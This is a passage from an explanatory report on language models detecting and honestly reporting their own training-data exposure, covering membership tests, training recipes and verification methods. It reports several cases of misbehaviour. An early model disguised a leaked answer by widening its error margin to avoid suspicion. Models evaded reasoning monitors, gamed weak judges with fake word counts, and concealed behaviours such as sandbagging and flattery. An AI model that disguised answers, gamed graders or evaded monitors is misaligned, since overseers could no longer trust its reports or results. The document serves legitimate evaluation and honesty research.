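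The method also misses some test awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less than the model stated openly. This is partly because 50 random tokens can easily miss the sentence where the model states its suspicion, but even tokens right beside such sentences often showed no awareness. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found only a weak correlation between the translations and a probe for test awareness, though the probe was itself noisy.

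False details are the most serious problem for item recognition. The verbalizer often makes false claims about the text, such as naming a specific Korean chronicle when the passage is about Korean historical records in general. Its claims are more reliable when they concern themes or recur across several tokens. For example, "This looks like a SWE-bench task" is a claim about a theme, whereas "This is the Django username problem, which I saw in training" would be a specific detail, the kind most often invented.

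The verbalizer also starts as a copy of the model under study, so it was probably trained on the same benchmarks. It could in principle recognize an item from the content of the activations and name it, even if the original model had not recognized it. To support a translation that names an item, researchers would also need to test new questions in the same format, where any claim of recognition must be false.

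### What silence in the reasoning can mean

Some later models mention being tested more often. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behavior, found test awareness in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. This figure shouldn't be compared with the 26 percent for Opus 4.6, because the tests and method were different.

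OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks "verbalized metagaming", which includes reasoning in the chain of thought about how the model will be graded or rewarded. A remark such as "I remember this problem" would count only if the model connected it with grading, so the measure doesn't show how often a model mentions recognizing an item.

The simplest reason a model doesn't mention having seen an item is that the exposure left nothing to notice. Anthropic confirmed that most of the question-and-answer pairs in CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark about scientific charts, were in Mythos Preview's training data. But the model scored higher on 100 altered questions than on the originals, so the exposure had no visible benefit and may have left little trace. A model may also remember an answer without knowing where it came from, as GPT-5.2 perhaps did with `edit_only`. Even a model that could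 recognize an item has little reason to say so, because doing so doesn't help solve the problem.

A model might reveal that it has memorized an item by contradicting itself, without saying that it recognizes the item. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe cases in which Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, although its own calculations kept producing 24. They had suspected that the model had memorized problems with incorrect answers. If so, its reasoning contained evidence of exposure but did not mention recognition.

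Models can also deliberately hide that they have seen an answer. An early version of Mythos Preview had been told not to look at certain records, but an overly broad database search showed it the answer to its task. It submitted the leaked value but widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Its chain of thought revealed this, but that may not always happen. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, largely in tests that told them to. It suggested that the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Giving a remembered answer needs little reasoning, so the risk may apply there.

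The less often models mention recognizing training items, the weaker silence is as evidence that an item was not in training. Suppose a model says it recognizes 3 percent of members and 0.5 percent of matched non-members, and half of all items are members. A remark would raise the probability that an item is a member from 50 to about 86 percent, while silence would lower it only to 49.4 percent. These rates are invented, but a remark shifts the probability much more than silence does whenever remarks are rare and false ones are much rarer still.

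## Training models to report familiarity honestly

Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting text and completing tasks. Neither requires the model to identify where a memory came from, so ordinary training gives it no incentive to report familiarity accurately. A developer who knows what is in the training data could reward accurate reports directly. No published study appears to have done this with items randomly assigned to the training data, but several have tried parts of this approach or trained models to report related facts about themselves.

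### A training recipe

A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect pairs of comparable new items from several sources, such as two coding exercises on the same topic or two news reports from the same week.
2. For each pair, flip a coin to decide which item goes into the training data. Vary the number of copies, for example from 1 to 32.
3. Train the model, including the usual post-training.
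4. Show the model items from some of the pairs and ask for the probability that each was in its training data. Penalize the squared difference between its answer and the truth, which is 1 for a member and 0 for a non-member.
5. Test the model on the remaining pairs, including pairs from sources that step 4 left out entirely.

Under the squared penalty, a model minimizes its expected penalty by stating its uncertainty accurately. If its evidence supports a probability of 0.8 and it reports r, the expected penalty is 0.8(1 − r)² + 0.2r². This is lowest, at 0.16, when r is 0.8. Reporting 1 would raise it to 0.20.

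The test in step 5 needs new items because training on a question in step 4 exposes the model to the item, even if the item was previously a non-member. The model may then recall the right answer instead of working it out.

The coin flip matters even more here than in a membership test. If the members are older than the non-members, a test will count knowledge of dates as recognition, but training will teach the model to rely on dates. A model that always answers 50 percent has an average penalty of 0.25. If the scores for members and non-members follow normal curves of equal width, evidence with an AUC of 0.60, the figure for Nik Khah's ordinary sentences, could lower the penalty only to about 0.24, while a cue with an AUC of 0.99, such as word counts on WikiMIA, could lower it to less than 0.05. The model would probably learn to use the cue long before it learned to use the trace.

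Testing the model on sources not used in step 4 can reveal shortcuts that survive the matching. Suppose the coding exercises lost their line breaks when the developer inserted them, and the developer then shows the model the inserted versions. The model could learn to answer "yes" when line breaks are missing, which would work on more exercises from that source but fail on news reports. A poor result on news reports could also mean that they leave a weaker trace in the model, so the developer should run an ordinary membership test on the same items.

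The model's answers will also depend on the share of members in step 4. Suppose half the items in that step were members, and the trained model later gives an 80 percent probability for an item from a collection where only 5 percent are members. The correct figure would be about 17 percent. The developer could vary the share of members during training and state it in the prompt.

### MIA-Tuner and the problem of dates

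The closest attempt to train the report itself dates from 2024. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MIA-Tuner*, trained a *soft prompt*, a short series of vectors that goes in front of the text and does the job of written instructions. A chat model received the soft prompt, a passage and a question about whether the passage belonged to its pretraining data. The score was

score = P("Yes") / P("No")

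and a score of at least 1 counted as "member". Training penalized wrong answers and any reply other than "Yes" or "No". It also included the usual loss for predicting text, so that the model could still answer questions. Base models can't answer such a question directly, so for them the soft prompt learned to widen the gap in loss between members and non-members.

The average AUC was 0.971 for the chat versions of six models and 0.980 for the base versions, compared with 0.633 and 0.775 for the best of the older tests. On Llama 2, 60 labeled examples were enough to reach an AUC above 0.95.

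These scores probably reflect the dates of the texts. Fu and colleagues introduced WikiMIA-24 for this study, taking members from Wikipedia articles created before 2017 and non-members from articles about events after March 2024. A text-only classifier scores 0.999 on that dataset, so MIA-Tuner did slightly worse than a method that doesn't use the model at all. The study's main comparison included seven membership tests but no text-only classifier. Sixty examples could easily teach a model to answer "No" to events from 2024, but they seem too few to teach it to use a faint trace left by training.

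The older tests all did worse on average on chat models than on base models, while MIA-Tuner did almost equally well on both. Fu and colleagues suggest that the soft prompt revived memories that chat training had weakened. But a chat model can identify the date of an event as easily as a base model can, so this result also fits the simpler explanation that MIA-Tuner relied on dates.

The study shows that chat models can easily learn to answer the question in the required form, and that they can also learn not to answer it. As a defense, Fu and colleagues trained models to avoid both "Yes" and "No", and detection fell below its level before MIA-Tuner. They decided against teaching the models to swap the two words, because anyone who noticed the swap could recover the right answers.

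### Drawing out memories with reinforcement learning

Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, trained models to reproduce the items and used their success as a membership test. Their Active Data Reconstruction Attack, or ADRA, needs no membership labels:

1. Give the model the opening of every candidate item, whether or not it is a member, and usually sample 32 continuations of each.
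2. Reward each continuation for the words and phrases it shares with the real ending.
3. Update the model with GRPO and repeat for 30 to 200 steps.
4. Sample new continuations and use their similarity to the real ending as the membership score.

The method assumes that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what is already in the weights, so members should become easier to reconstruct than non-members. But the reward also gives the model information about the endings of non-members. To limit this, Yin and colleagues compared each continuation with the real ending and seven from other candidates, and rewarded the best match.

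A second version, ADRA+, uses an ordinary membership test such as Min-K%++ to decide how much the real ending should count:

reward = p × (best match among all eight) + (1 − p) × (best match among the other seven)

In ADRA+, p is higher for items that the ordinary test rates as likely members. Suppose a continuation has a similarity of 0.5 to the real ending and at most 0.2 to the others. The reward is 0.44 if p is 0.8, but 0.29 if p is 0.3. ADRA+ can therefore amplify the test's mistakes as well as its correct guesses.

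The table gives the AUC on five of the datasets:

| Items | Difference between members and non-members | ADRA+ | Sampling without training | Best loss-based test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems | Random split | 0.705 | 0.595 | 0.703 |
| AIME problems | 2021–2024 or 2025 | 0.859 | 0.727 | 0.783 |
| Research papers | Older or newer | 0.924 | 0.815 | 0.711 |
| WikiMIA-2024-Hard | Older or newer versions of articles | 0.606 | 0.543 | 0.506 |
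| Chatbot conversations | In Tulu 3's training mix or left out | 0.656 | 0.569 | 0.662 |

The random split of olympiad problems is the fairest test. ADRA+ clearly beat sampling without training there but only tied with the reference-model test, though it has the practical advantage of not needing a reference model. Each run used just 32 members and 32 non-members, so the margin of error for a single run would be about ±0.13, although averaging several runs reduces it.

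The highest scores in the table come from groups that differ in date. On the research papers, Min-K%++ had an AUC of 0.374, so it usually gave non-members higher membership scores than members. This suggests that the groups differed in more than exposure. Yin and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.984 for distinguishing DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which a student model had trained on, from Gemini's reasoning about the same problems. The student may have learned DeepSeek's general style, which would produce a high score even on problems it had not seen in training.

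The choice of reinforcement learning seems to matter. In a comparison on AIME problems, the AUC rose during reinforcement learning but fell during supervised training. This fits the finding in *From Representation to Readout* that such training mainly changes how strongly predictions reflect information already in the activations.

In ADRA, a program compares the model's continuations with the real endings, so the model does not report familiarity itself. Asking the trained model whether it had seen the items would not make sense, because ADRA trains it on all of them. But ADRA suggests that a model's weights contain more evidence of exposure than its ordinary output shows. Reinforcement learning that rewards accurate reports, as in step 4 of the recipe, might help a model use that evidence.

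### Counting documents from memory

In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's output could reflect how many documents on a subject it had trained on. They invented between 1,000 and 64,000 diarists, gave each between one and eight diary entries, and trained models on the entries as separate documents. They then asked the models for all of a diarist's entries in order. An answer counted as correct only if it had the right number of entries and no errors in their content.

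The researchers trained the models on 90 percent of these questions with their answers and used the rest for validation and testing. With 8,000 diarists, small OPT and Pythia models recalled a seemingly random number of entries, while larger ones increasingly recalled the right number. Flan-T5 models needed more diarists before they showed the same pattern. Accuracy did not fall when a diarist had more entries.

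The result is encouraging because the model had to combine information from several training documents, and the question didn't reveal how many there were. But the model may not have had a count to report. Each entry began with the person's name and a number, so the model could have recited one entry after another until no further one seemed likely. Every diarist also appeared in the training data, so the model never had to say that it had seen nothing. And because the entries were all different documents, the test didn't measure how many times the model had seen the same one. A closer test would include diarists with no entries and ask how many times the model had seen a particular entry.

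When Prato and colleagues trained models on the diaries and then on the questions, the models forgot the diaries. Training on both together solved the problem. Step 4 of the recipe could similarly erase the traces it is supposed to teach the model to report. The developer should therefore keep that training light and check afterward that a membership test still works.

### Learning to explain internal computations

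A trace in the activations is useful for a familiarity report only if the model can learn to put it into words. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, a study first released in November 2025, trained models to describe three things about a target model:

- what kind of text activates an internal feature
- how the output would change if researchers replaced some of its activations
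- how the output would change if they removed part of the input

The correct answers came from established interpretability methods. For the feature descriptions, the target was Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model rated the explanations from 0 to 100, and a trained copy of the target scored 76, compared with 70 for Qwen3-8B and at most 74 for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. A baseline that reused the description of the most similar training feature scored 58.5. The gap between the trained copy and the other two models was wider on whole activations, which the models had not trained on. On a different measure, how well a description predicts where the activation is strong, the trained copy scored 50, Qwen3-8B 21 and Llama 3.1 70B at most 34.

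Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence of privileged access, but the older Llama 3 8B explained the target about as well as a copy of the target did. The advantage may therefore come from having similar activations, the objection Song and colleagues raised in the wider dispute over introspection. A familiarity report has to depend on a much smaller difference, because two nearly identical models can differ in whether they trained on one item.

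The researchers also gave the model the relevant feature as part of its input, but a model reporting familiarity would have to find the trace itself while reading the item. The study's most useful finding for the recipe is that tens of thousands of examples with known answers were enough to teach the model to explain new features.

### One adapter for many models

A developer could force a model to rely on its weights by training it on questions whose correct answer depends on the model and not on the text. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues did this for learned behaviors in *Introspection Adapters* (2026). They made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to show a known behavior, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained one *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, that made each version describe its own behavior when asked.

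Some of the descriptions were invented, so the researchers added a second stage, direct preference optimization, which trains the adapter to prefer the more accurate of two responses. This improved the descriptions of both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of behavior.

AuditBench is a benchmark of 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as flattering users. An AI investigator using the adapter identified a model's hidden behavior 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model, so the 59 percent figure is not the accuracy of a single report.

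The adapter still often made models claim a behavior from its training when they had none of those behaviors. In one test, models that deliberately underperformed mentioned some form of underperformance in 33.0 percent of responses, but models with other hidden behaviors also did so in 15.8 percent. If one model in 20 underperformed and these rates held, only about 10 percent of such claims would be true. In a separate experiment, an adapter also trained on yes-or-no questions was right more than 90 percent of the time about whether a model had a given behavior. Yes-or-no questions are closer to a familiarity question, but the experiment used the same kinds of behavior as the adapter's training.

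A developer could improve the recipe by making many copies of a model, training each on a different random half of the same items, and then training one adapter across all the copies to report familiarity. Each item would be in the training data for about half the copies. The adapter could not learn the answers from dates or style, because the correct answer for the same text would be "yes" for some copies and "no" for others. LiRA already trains its comparison models on random halves of a dataset. The final test should use both new items and new copies.

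Reporting familiarity could be harder than reporting behaviors for two reasons. Shenoy and colleagues usually trained each behavior on hundreds or thousands of examples, while an item may appear only once. Their method also works less well for behaviors already present in the original model. The model described a hidden behavior in 22 to 26 percent of responses when they added it after training the adapter, but in 8 to 10 percent when it was there from the start. Benchmark questions usually enter a model's data during its main training, so all copies of the model would share that exposure. An adapter that learned to report recent additions might miss those questions.

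### When the label and the trace disagree

A membership label stays the same even though further training can weaken the trace an item left in the model. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied a similar mismatch in *Introspective Coupling*. They asked models whether they would change their answer to a question if a hint were removed from the prompt. The training labels described the model's original behavior, but its behavior shifted during training, so some labels became wrong.

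The trained models' explanations matched their current behavior better than they matched the behavior described in the labels. When the two differed, Qwen3-8B's explanations matched its current behavior 79 percent of the time on questions with hints, 82 percent on moral judgments, and 63 percent on decisions to refuse a request. The effect disappeared without an extra penalty that kept the model's behavior close to the original. Similar internal changes affected both the behavior and the explanation, which suggests the two partly shared a mechanism.

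In an experiment with deliberately wrong labels, the effect appeared when at least 70 percent of the labels matched current behavior and collapsed at 60 percent. This could be a problem for familiarity reports, because if the trace is as faint as it was for Nik Khah's ordinary sentences, yes-or-no judgments based on it would match fewer than 60 percent of the true labels. The threshold comes from one model and one task, and other experiments in the study suggest that label agreement isn't the only factor. Still, it is a reason to start with items that leave a strong trace, such as those that appear many times in the training data.

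Guo and colleagues wanted explanations to follow a model's current behavior, but whether an item was in the training data is a fact about the past. If a model has completely forgotten a training item, an honest report of its present state would give a probability of membership equal to the share of training items in the collection.

### Internal marks of faithful reports

A model can give accurate reports for the wrong reason. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for evidence inside the model that a report shares a cause with the behavior it describes. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters with hidden preferences, but never to describe those preferences. For example, one character choosing a washing machine might care a lot about noise and little about price.

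After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices correlated strongly with the hidden preferences (0.82), but its descriptions correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Accurate reports emerged much later than the behavior. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to make the right choices but usually did not learn to describe them. If familiarity reports develop in the same way, a failure in a small or briefly trained model would be weak evidence of what a larger one could learn.

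The researchers then trained small adapters on new characters, starting from either the early or the late version. For each adapter, they estimated which weights mattered for making choices and which mattered for describing preferences, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for 32 faithful models and 0.08 for 32 unfaithful ones. The two groups' scores overlapped, so the researchers could use them to tell the groups apart but not to reliably classify an individual model. A model that gives the right description through a separate mechanism may also score low.

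For familiarity, researchers could compare the weights that make an item easier to predict with those that make the model answer "yes". A strong overlap would suggest that the report depends on exposure, although the prediction and the report could also both depend on general knowledge of the subject. Items in random pairs would help separate exposure from general knowledge. The model in this study learned simple preferences from many examples, whereas a single item might leave too faint a trace for the comparison to work.

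### Rewarding confessions separately

A model might be able to report familiarity accurately but still have a reason not to. OpenAI's confession training addresses a similar problem with misbehavior. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model answers a request, then writes a second output that lists what a good answer required and whether it complied. The reward for this confession depends only on its honesty, and admitting to a violation does not reduce the reward for the original answer.

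Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50 percent chance of fooling the tests, so it earns more reward by cheating. If it then lies about the cheating, it might also fool the judge half the time. But it can instead confess and point to what it did. If the judge accepts that confession more than half the time, the model earns more by confessing than by lying.

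One test of this used a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at noticing failures in the answers. But the confessions became more accurate during training, approaching 100 percent. The same weak model judged both the answers and the confessions. In later tests on other kinds of misbehavior, training made models more likely to admit a violation clearly instead of saying they were unsure.

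A developer could add a question about familiarity to the confession and keep the separate reward. A judge can usually check an admission of cheating against the answer itself, but would need the training records to check a report of familiarity, because the answer seldom contains evidence of what was in the training data. Models were also less likely to confess when they had broken a rule through confusion than when they had done so intentionally. A model that remembers an answer without knowing where it came from is more like a confused model than one that breaks a rule intentionally.

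Confession training could work better for information that the model knows it should not have used. For example, the early version of Claude Mythos Preview that disguised a leaked answer could have confessed by pointing to the database search where it found the answer.

### How credit for unflagged answers distorts the report

A simple calculation shows why the two rewards need to be separate. Suppose a developer asks a model for the probability r that a test question was in its training data. To discourage the use of memorized answers, the developer gives less credit for an answer when r is higher. The model's evidence supports a probability of p. The answer earns a credit of c(1 − r), and the report has a squared-error penalty with weight w. The expected reward is

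R(r) = c(1 − r) − w[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²]

Its slope with respect to r is

−c + 2w(p − r)

Setting this to zero gives the best report:

r = p − c/(2w)

If p is 0.8, w is 1 and c is 0.6, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting 0.5, even though it has good evidence that it has seen the question. Its expected reward is then 0.05, compared with −0.04 for the honest report of 0.8. With the same w and c, the best report is zero if p is 0.3 or lower.

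Increasing the penalty reduces the bias, but some remains at any finite weight. With w at 3, the best report in this example is 0.7. The AUC might not reveal this bias, because subtracting the same amount from every report leaves their order unchanged. The developer would have to check whether about 80 percent of the items with a stated probability of 80 percent were members.

A model can also be biased toward over-reporting familiarity. If the developer removes flagged questions from the test score, a model can raise its average by flagging questions it expects to get wrong. This incentive acts like a negative c. With c at −0.2 and the other values unchanged, the best report rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

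If the answer's credit does not depend on the report, the derivative no longer contains c, and the best report is p for any positive w. During training, the developer should therefore score answers without using the familiarity reports and reward the reports only for accuracy. Flags can still help people interpret the test results, but they should not influence which version the developer keeps. Choosing the version with the highest score on unflagged questions would again favor models that flag their mistakes and leave their memorized answers unflagged.

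## How to check a model's claim that it has seen an item

To reward or grade a model's familiarity reports, someone has to know which items the model trained on. For most commercial models, only the developer has the training data, and even the developer can overlook a copy of an item in it. Outsiders can sometimes create items that they know the model has or hasn't trained on. Otherwise they must rely on weaker evidence, which is often about a whole benchmark rather than a single item.

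### Searching the training data

When the training data is public, one can check the claim by searching the data for the item. Finding the full text nearly proves the claim, as long as the developer used that part of the data. A failed search is much weaker evidence against it, because an exact search misses copies with small formatting changes and nearly all paraphrases.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data by meaning instead:

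1. Convert every training text and benchmark question into a list of numbers, using a model that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings.
2. For each question, find the 100 training texts with the most similar lists.
3. Ask a language model whether each of these texts is a semantic duplicate of the question.

Researchers found no exact copies of MBPP's exercises in Olmo 3's training data, only semantic duplicates. So if the model said it had seen item 297, the list-flattening exercise, an exact search would contradict it.

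If a model was trained on a semantic duplicate of an item but not on the item itself, "This text was in my training data" would be false, because a semantic duplicate doesn't count as exposure, but "I have met this problem before" would be true. Researchers should therefore ask about the text and the problem separately. They should also avoid using items with known semantic duplicates as non-members, since a "yes" to one of these is not clearly a mistake.

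Searching by meaning can't prove that an item is absent either. On CodeForces, a set of programming contest problems, the researchers found semantic duplicates for 77.5 percent of the problems when they checked the 100 closest texts, but for only 28.4 percent when they checked just the closest one. They also searched all of Olmo 3's instruction training data but only 1 percent of its main training data. If ten copies of a text were scattered at random through the main data, a 1 percent sample would have about a 10 percent chance of including at least one.

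MBPP can't test whether a model recognizes coding problems from training, because it has no unfamiliar problems for comparison. Its exercises are so basic that all of them have duplicates in the training data, so a model that always claimed to have seen the problem would always be right.

### Planting items before training

Benchmark authors can put a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, in their files. Developers can then search for the string and remove those files from the training data. If a model later reproduces the string, it has probably trained on something that contained it.

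Zhang and colleagues point out several weaknesses. Many copies of test questions lack the string, because someone removed it or because the questions come from older sources that never had it. The string can also appear on pages that discuss the benchmark without including its questions. And since a benchmark usually has one string for all its items, reproducing it doesn't show which questions the model saw.

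A *copyright trap* is a made-up passage that an author hides in their own work, often many times, to test later whether a model trained on it. For a fair comparison, the author can generate 1,000 random passages in the same way, pick one by lottery to publish, and keep the other 999 secret. If a model has never trained on the published passage, its loss on that passage is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it is the lowest is 1 in 1,000. The secret passages are perfectly matched non-members, which most membership tests lack.

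The same design could test familiarity reports. A researcher would ask the model whether it has seen each of the 1,000 passages, then check whether the published one gets an unusually high probability. With a few hundred traps from different lotteries, even a small tendency to favor the published passages would be detectable.

The author knows for certain that the secret passages weren't in the training data, but not that the published one was. A web crawler might never visit the page, and the developer might filter out strange text or remove repeated passages. If the model doesn't recognize the published passage, it may be unable to, or it may never have been trained on it. Random passages may also be easier to recognize than ordinary prose, so recognizing them wouldn't show that a model can recognize a news report it saw once.

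### Training twin models

A developer can find out for certain whether a model has seen an item by training two models that differ only in whether the item was in their data. Training a large model twice is not worthwhile for one item, but a single pair can cover thousands of items if a coin flip decides which ones go into the data. Banaei and colleagues did this for a late stage of training with a pair of OLMo 2 models.

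Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment with rewritten MuSR questions also included a twin that saw none of them. As far as the researchers could find, Olmo 3's data had no duplicates of MuSR. Both twins started from the same model and trained on 10,000 examples. For one twin, they replaced 500 of these with four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR questions. They then did the same with Qwen3. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

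| Model and questions | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, all questions | 42.8 | 40.4 |
| Clean twin, all questions | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| Contaminated twin, practiced half | 66.4 | 65.6 |
| Contaminated twin, other half | 54.4 | 52.0 |

The contaminated Olmo 3 scored 16.4 points higher on the practiced half than its clean twin did on the whole benchmark. (The paper's text gives 12 points, which is the gap between the contaminated twin's two halves.) The effect on the other half is much less certain. The contaminated model gained 11.6 points there, but the clean twin gained 7.2 without training on any MuSR questions, which leaves about 4 points for contamination. With only 125 questions in each half, a 4-point difference is within the noise, and Qwen3 showed no such gain.

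Without the clean twin, the whole rise would have looked like an effect of contamination. But a twin comparison can still be misleading if the two halves differ. The clean Qwen3 improved most on the half that its contaminated twin had not been trained on, so it would be safer to compare the twins on each half separately. Several pairs of twins would be better than one, since Hayes and colleagues found that changing only the order of the training data can change the verdict on an item.

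These experiments measured accuracy, but the researchers did not ask either twin whether it had seen the questions. That would be easy to add, because they already know which questions each twin saw.

### Tests on whole datasets

Outsiders usually can't search the training data or train a matching model without the item, but they can pool evidence from many items. Suppose a membership test has an AUC of 0.55, and the scores for members (items in the training data) and non-members follow normal distributions of equal width. If half of the items are members, the test can classify at most 54 percent of them correctly. But if a researcher compares 1,000 members with 1,000 non-members, the gap between the average scores will typically be about four times its standard error, which would almost never happen by chance.

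Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, turned this into a procedure for authors who suspect that a model trained on their work. The author needs a suspect set, such as published chapters, and a comparison set of the same kind that nobody else has seen, such as unpublished drafts. The steps are:

1. Split each set into parts A and B.
2. Run many membership tests on part A of both sets.
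3. Train a simple linear model to combine the tests, giving more weight to those that separate the two sets.
4. Apply the combined score to part B and use a t-test to check whether the suspect texts and the comparison texts have different averages.

Step 3 is there because no single membership test worked on every kind of text. Step 4 uses new texts, so the procedure can't succeed just by fitting chance differences in part A.

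They tried this on Pythia models, using training and held-out text from the Pile. With 1,000 texts, the p-value was below 0.1 for every part of the Pile. That threshold is lenient, since a valid test would give a p-value that low in one in ten comparisons even if the model had trained on neither set of text. But when they compared two sets of held-out text, the p-value was always above 0.5, so the test seems to produce fewer false positives than the threshold suggests.

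Choosing the comparison set is the hard part. Maini and colleagues used held-out Wikipedia articles from the Pile as the suspect set and articles from after 2023 as the comparison set. Pythia had trained on neither, but the Min-K% test separated them with an AUC of about 0.7, apparently because of their dates. An author who compared their old books with their recent drafts could wrongly conclude, for the same reason, that a model had trained on the books.

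The order test needs no unpublished text. If the order of questions in a benchmark file is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the file should not systematically give that order a higher probability than others. Zhang and colleagues describe this test as one of the main ways to estimate the overlap between a benchmark and the training data without seeing that data. A researcher can compute the probability the model gives to the whole list in its published order and in 99 random orders. If the published order gets the highest probability, the p-value is 1/100.

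A preference for the published order is hard to explain by general knowledge or good reasoning, so a positive result is good evidence that the model trained on the file. This holds only if the order is arbitrary. If the questions run from easy to hard or are grouped by topic, a model could prefer the published order without having seen it. The test also doesn't detect training on the same questions when they appeared separately or in a different order, and it may work only if the file appeared several times in the training data.

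Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, introduced CoDeC, which measures whether an example from a dataset helps a model predict another item from the same dataset. For each item x,

change(x) = average log-probability of x after another item − average log-probability of x alone

The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which this change is negative. An example normally helps with an unfamiliar dataset because it shows the model the format and style. If the model has already learned these in training, the example adds little and may disrupt what it has memorized. Suppose one question's average log-probability rises from −1.20 to −1.05 when another question comes first, while a second question's falls from −0.60 to −0.66. Only the second counts toward the score. If the log-probability falls for 85 out of 100 questions,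 the score is 85 percent.

CoDeC separated datasets that models had trained on from newer ones with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.896 for the zlib test and 0.757 for the loss test. These AUCs are for classifying whole datasets, so they are not comparable with the AUCs for single items. The two groups also contained different kinds of data, since the training datasets were parts of large training corpora, while the newer ones included benchmarks and news. Benchmark questions tend to share a format, which could make examples more helpful whether or not a model has seen the questions.

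The best evidence for CoDeC comes from training models further on particular datasets, because this changes a model's exposure to a dataset without changing the dataset. The score rose above 90 percent every time. But after a model was trained on part of MMLU, the score was also high on MMLU questions it had not seen. Zawalski and colleagues accept that a high score doesn't prove the dataset was in the training data, since very similar text could have the same effect. They treat scores above 80 percent as a warning and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset, because a few unseen datasets scored as high as 60 percent.

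### From a dataset to one item

If one of these tests shows that a model trained on a benchmark, the model's claim to have seen question 17 is more believable, but that question may still not have been in the training data. For example, the training data might include only a website's copy of 300 of the benchmark's 1,000 questions. Before considering the model's claim, the chance that any given question was among those 300 is 30 percent. A model that claimed to have seen all 1,000 would be wrong about 700.

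A negative result for the whole dataset doesn't refute a model's claim that it has seen one question. If someone posted only question 17 on a forum, the model could have seen it there, but the post would barely affect an average over 1,000 questions and wouldn't reveal the order in which the dataset was published.

CoDeC is especially unsuited to checking claims about single items, because it also responds to unseen questions from a familiar dataset. A model that had learned MMLU's style could similarly report having seen an MMLU question that was new to it. CoDeC's result would then match the model's false report, so a match is not evidence that the model has seen the question.

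Evidence about a dataset is most useful for estimating the base rate, the share of its items that the model has seen. The base rate strongly affects how often the model's claims are right.

### How often a claim is right

Suppose a model has seen 20 of 1,000 items. It claims to have seen 60 percent of these 20, and it wrongly claims to have seen 5 percent of the other 980. That makes 12 true claims and 49 false ones, so only about 20 percent of its claims are right. The table also shows what happens if the false positive rate is lower or the model has seen more of the items:

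| Items seen | False positive rate | True claims | False claims | Share of claims that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 12 | 4.9 | 71% |
| 200 | 5% | 120 | 40 | 75% |

Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth makes a large difference in the first case, but it is hard to confirm that a model's rate is that low. If a researcher tests 100 known non-members and gets no false claims, the true rate could still be about 3 percent, and at that rate only 29 percent of the claims would be right. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.5 percent, the researcher would need to test about 600 known non-members and get no false claims.

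A second check, such as a recall probe, can help. Suppose the probe succeeds on 30 percent of seen items and 1 percent of unseen ones, and the researcher runs it on the 61 items that the model claimed to have seen. On average it would confirm 3.6 of the 12 true claims and 0.5 of the 49 false ones, so about 88 percent of the confirmed claims would be right. This assumes that the model and the probe make unrelated mistakes. The second check adds less if both wrongly flag unseen formulaic questions as seen.

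### Calibration and silence

If a model gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, researchers can check its *calibration*, meaning whether those probabilities match the share of items that were in its training data. They group items by stated probability and count how many in each group the model was trained on.

Good calibration isn't enough to make reports useful. If a model has seen 20 of 1,000 items and gives every item a probability of 2 percent, it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the items it has seen from the rest. Researchers therefore also need to check the AUC.

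Overall accuracy is a poor measure when few items are members. The model that made 12 true claims and 49 false ones was correct on 94.3 percent of the 1,000 items, counting its correct denials. A model that denied having seen any of the items would be correct on 98 percent. A developer who chose between them by accuracy would pick the model that never reports having seen an item.

Denials and silence therefore need checking too. In the same example, the model makes no claim about 939 items, and 8 of them (0.9 percent) were in its training data. That share is low mostly because few of the 1,000 items were in the training data. If half of them had been, with the same rates, about 30 percent of the items the model made no claim about would be from its training data. Random checks are inefficient when such items are rare. Checking 100 of the 939 items at random would have only about a 59 percent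 chance of including any of the 8.

It makes more sense to search the training data for items where the model's working suggests memory. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes an AIME problem whose answer is the sum of a fraction's two parts. The model's working contained a small mistake and ended with 27903 + 32768, which is 60671, but it gave the answer as 237, which was correct. Anthropic then searched the training data and found that rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by models had survived its filters. It doesn't say whether this problem was among them, but a contradiction between the working and the answer is a good reason to search.

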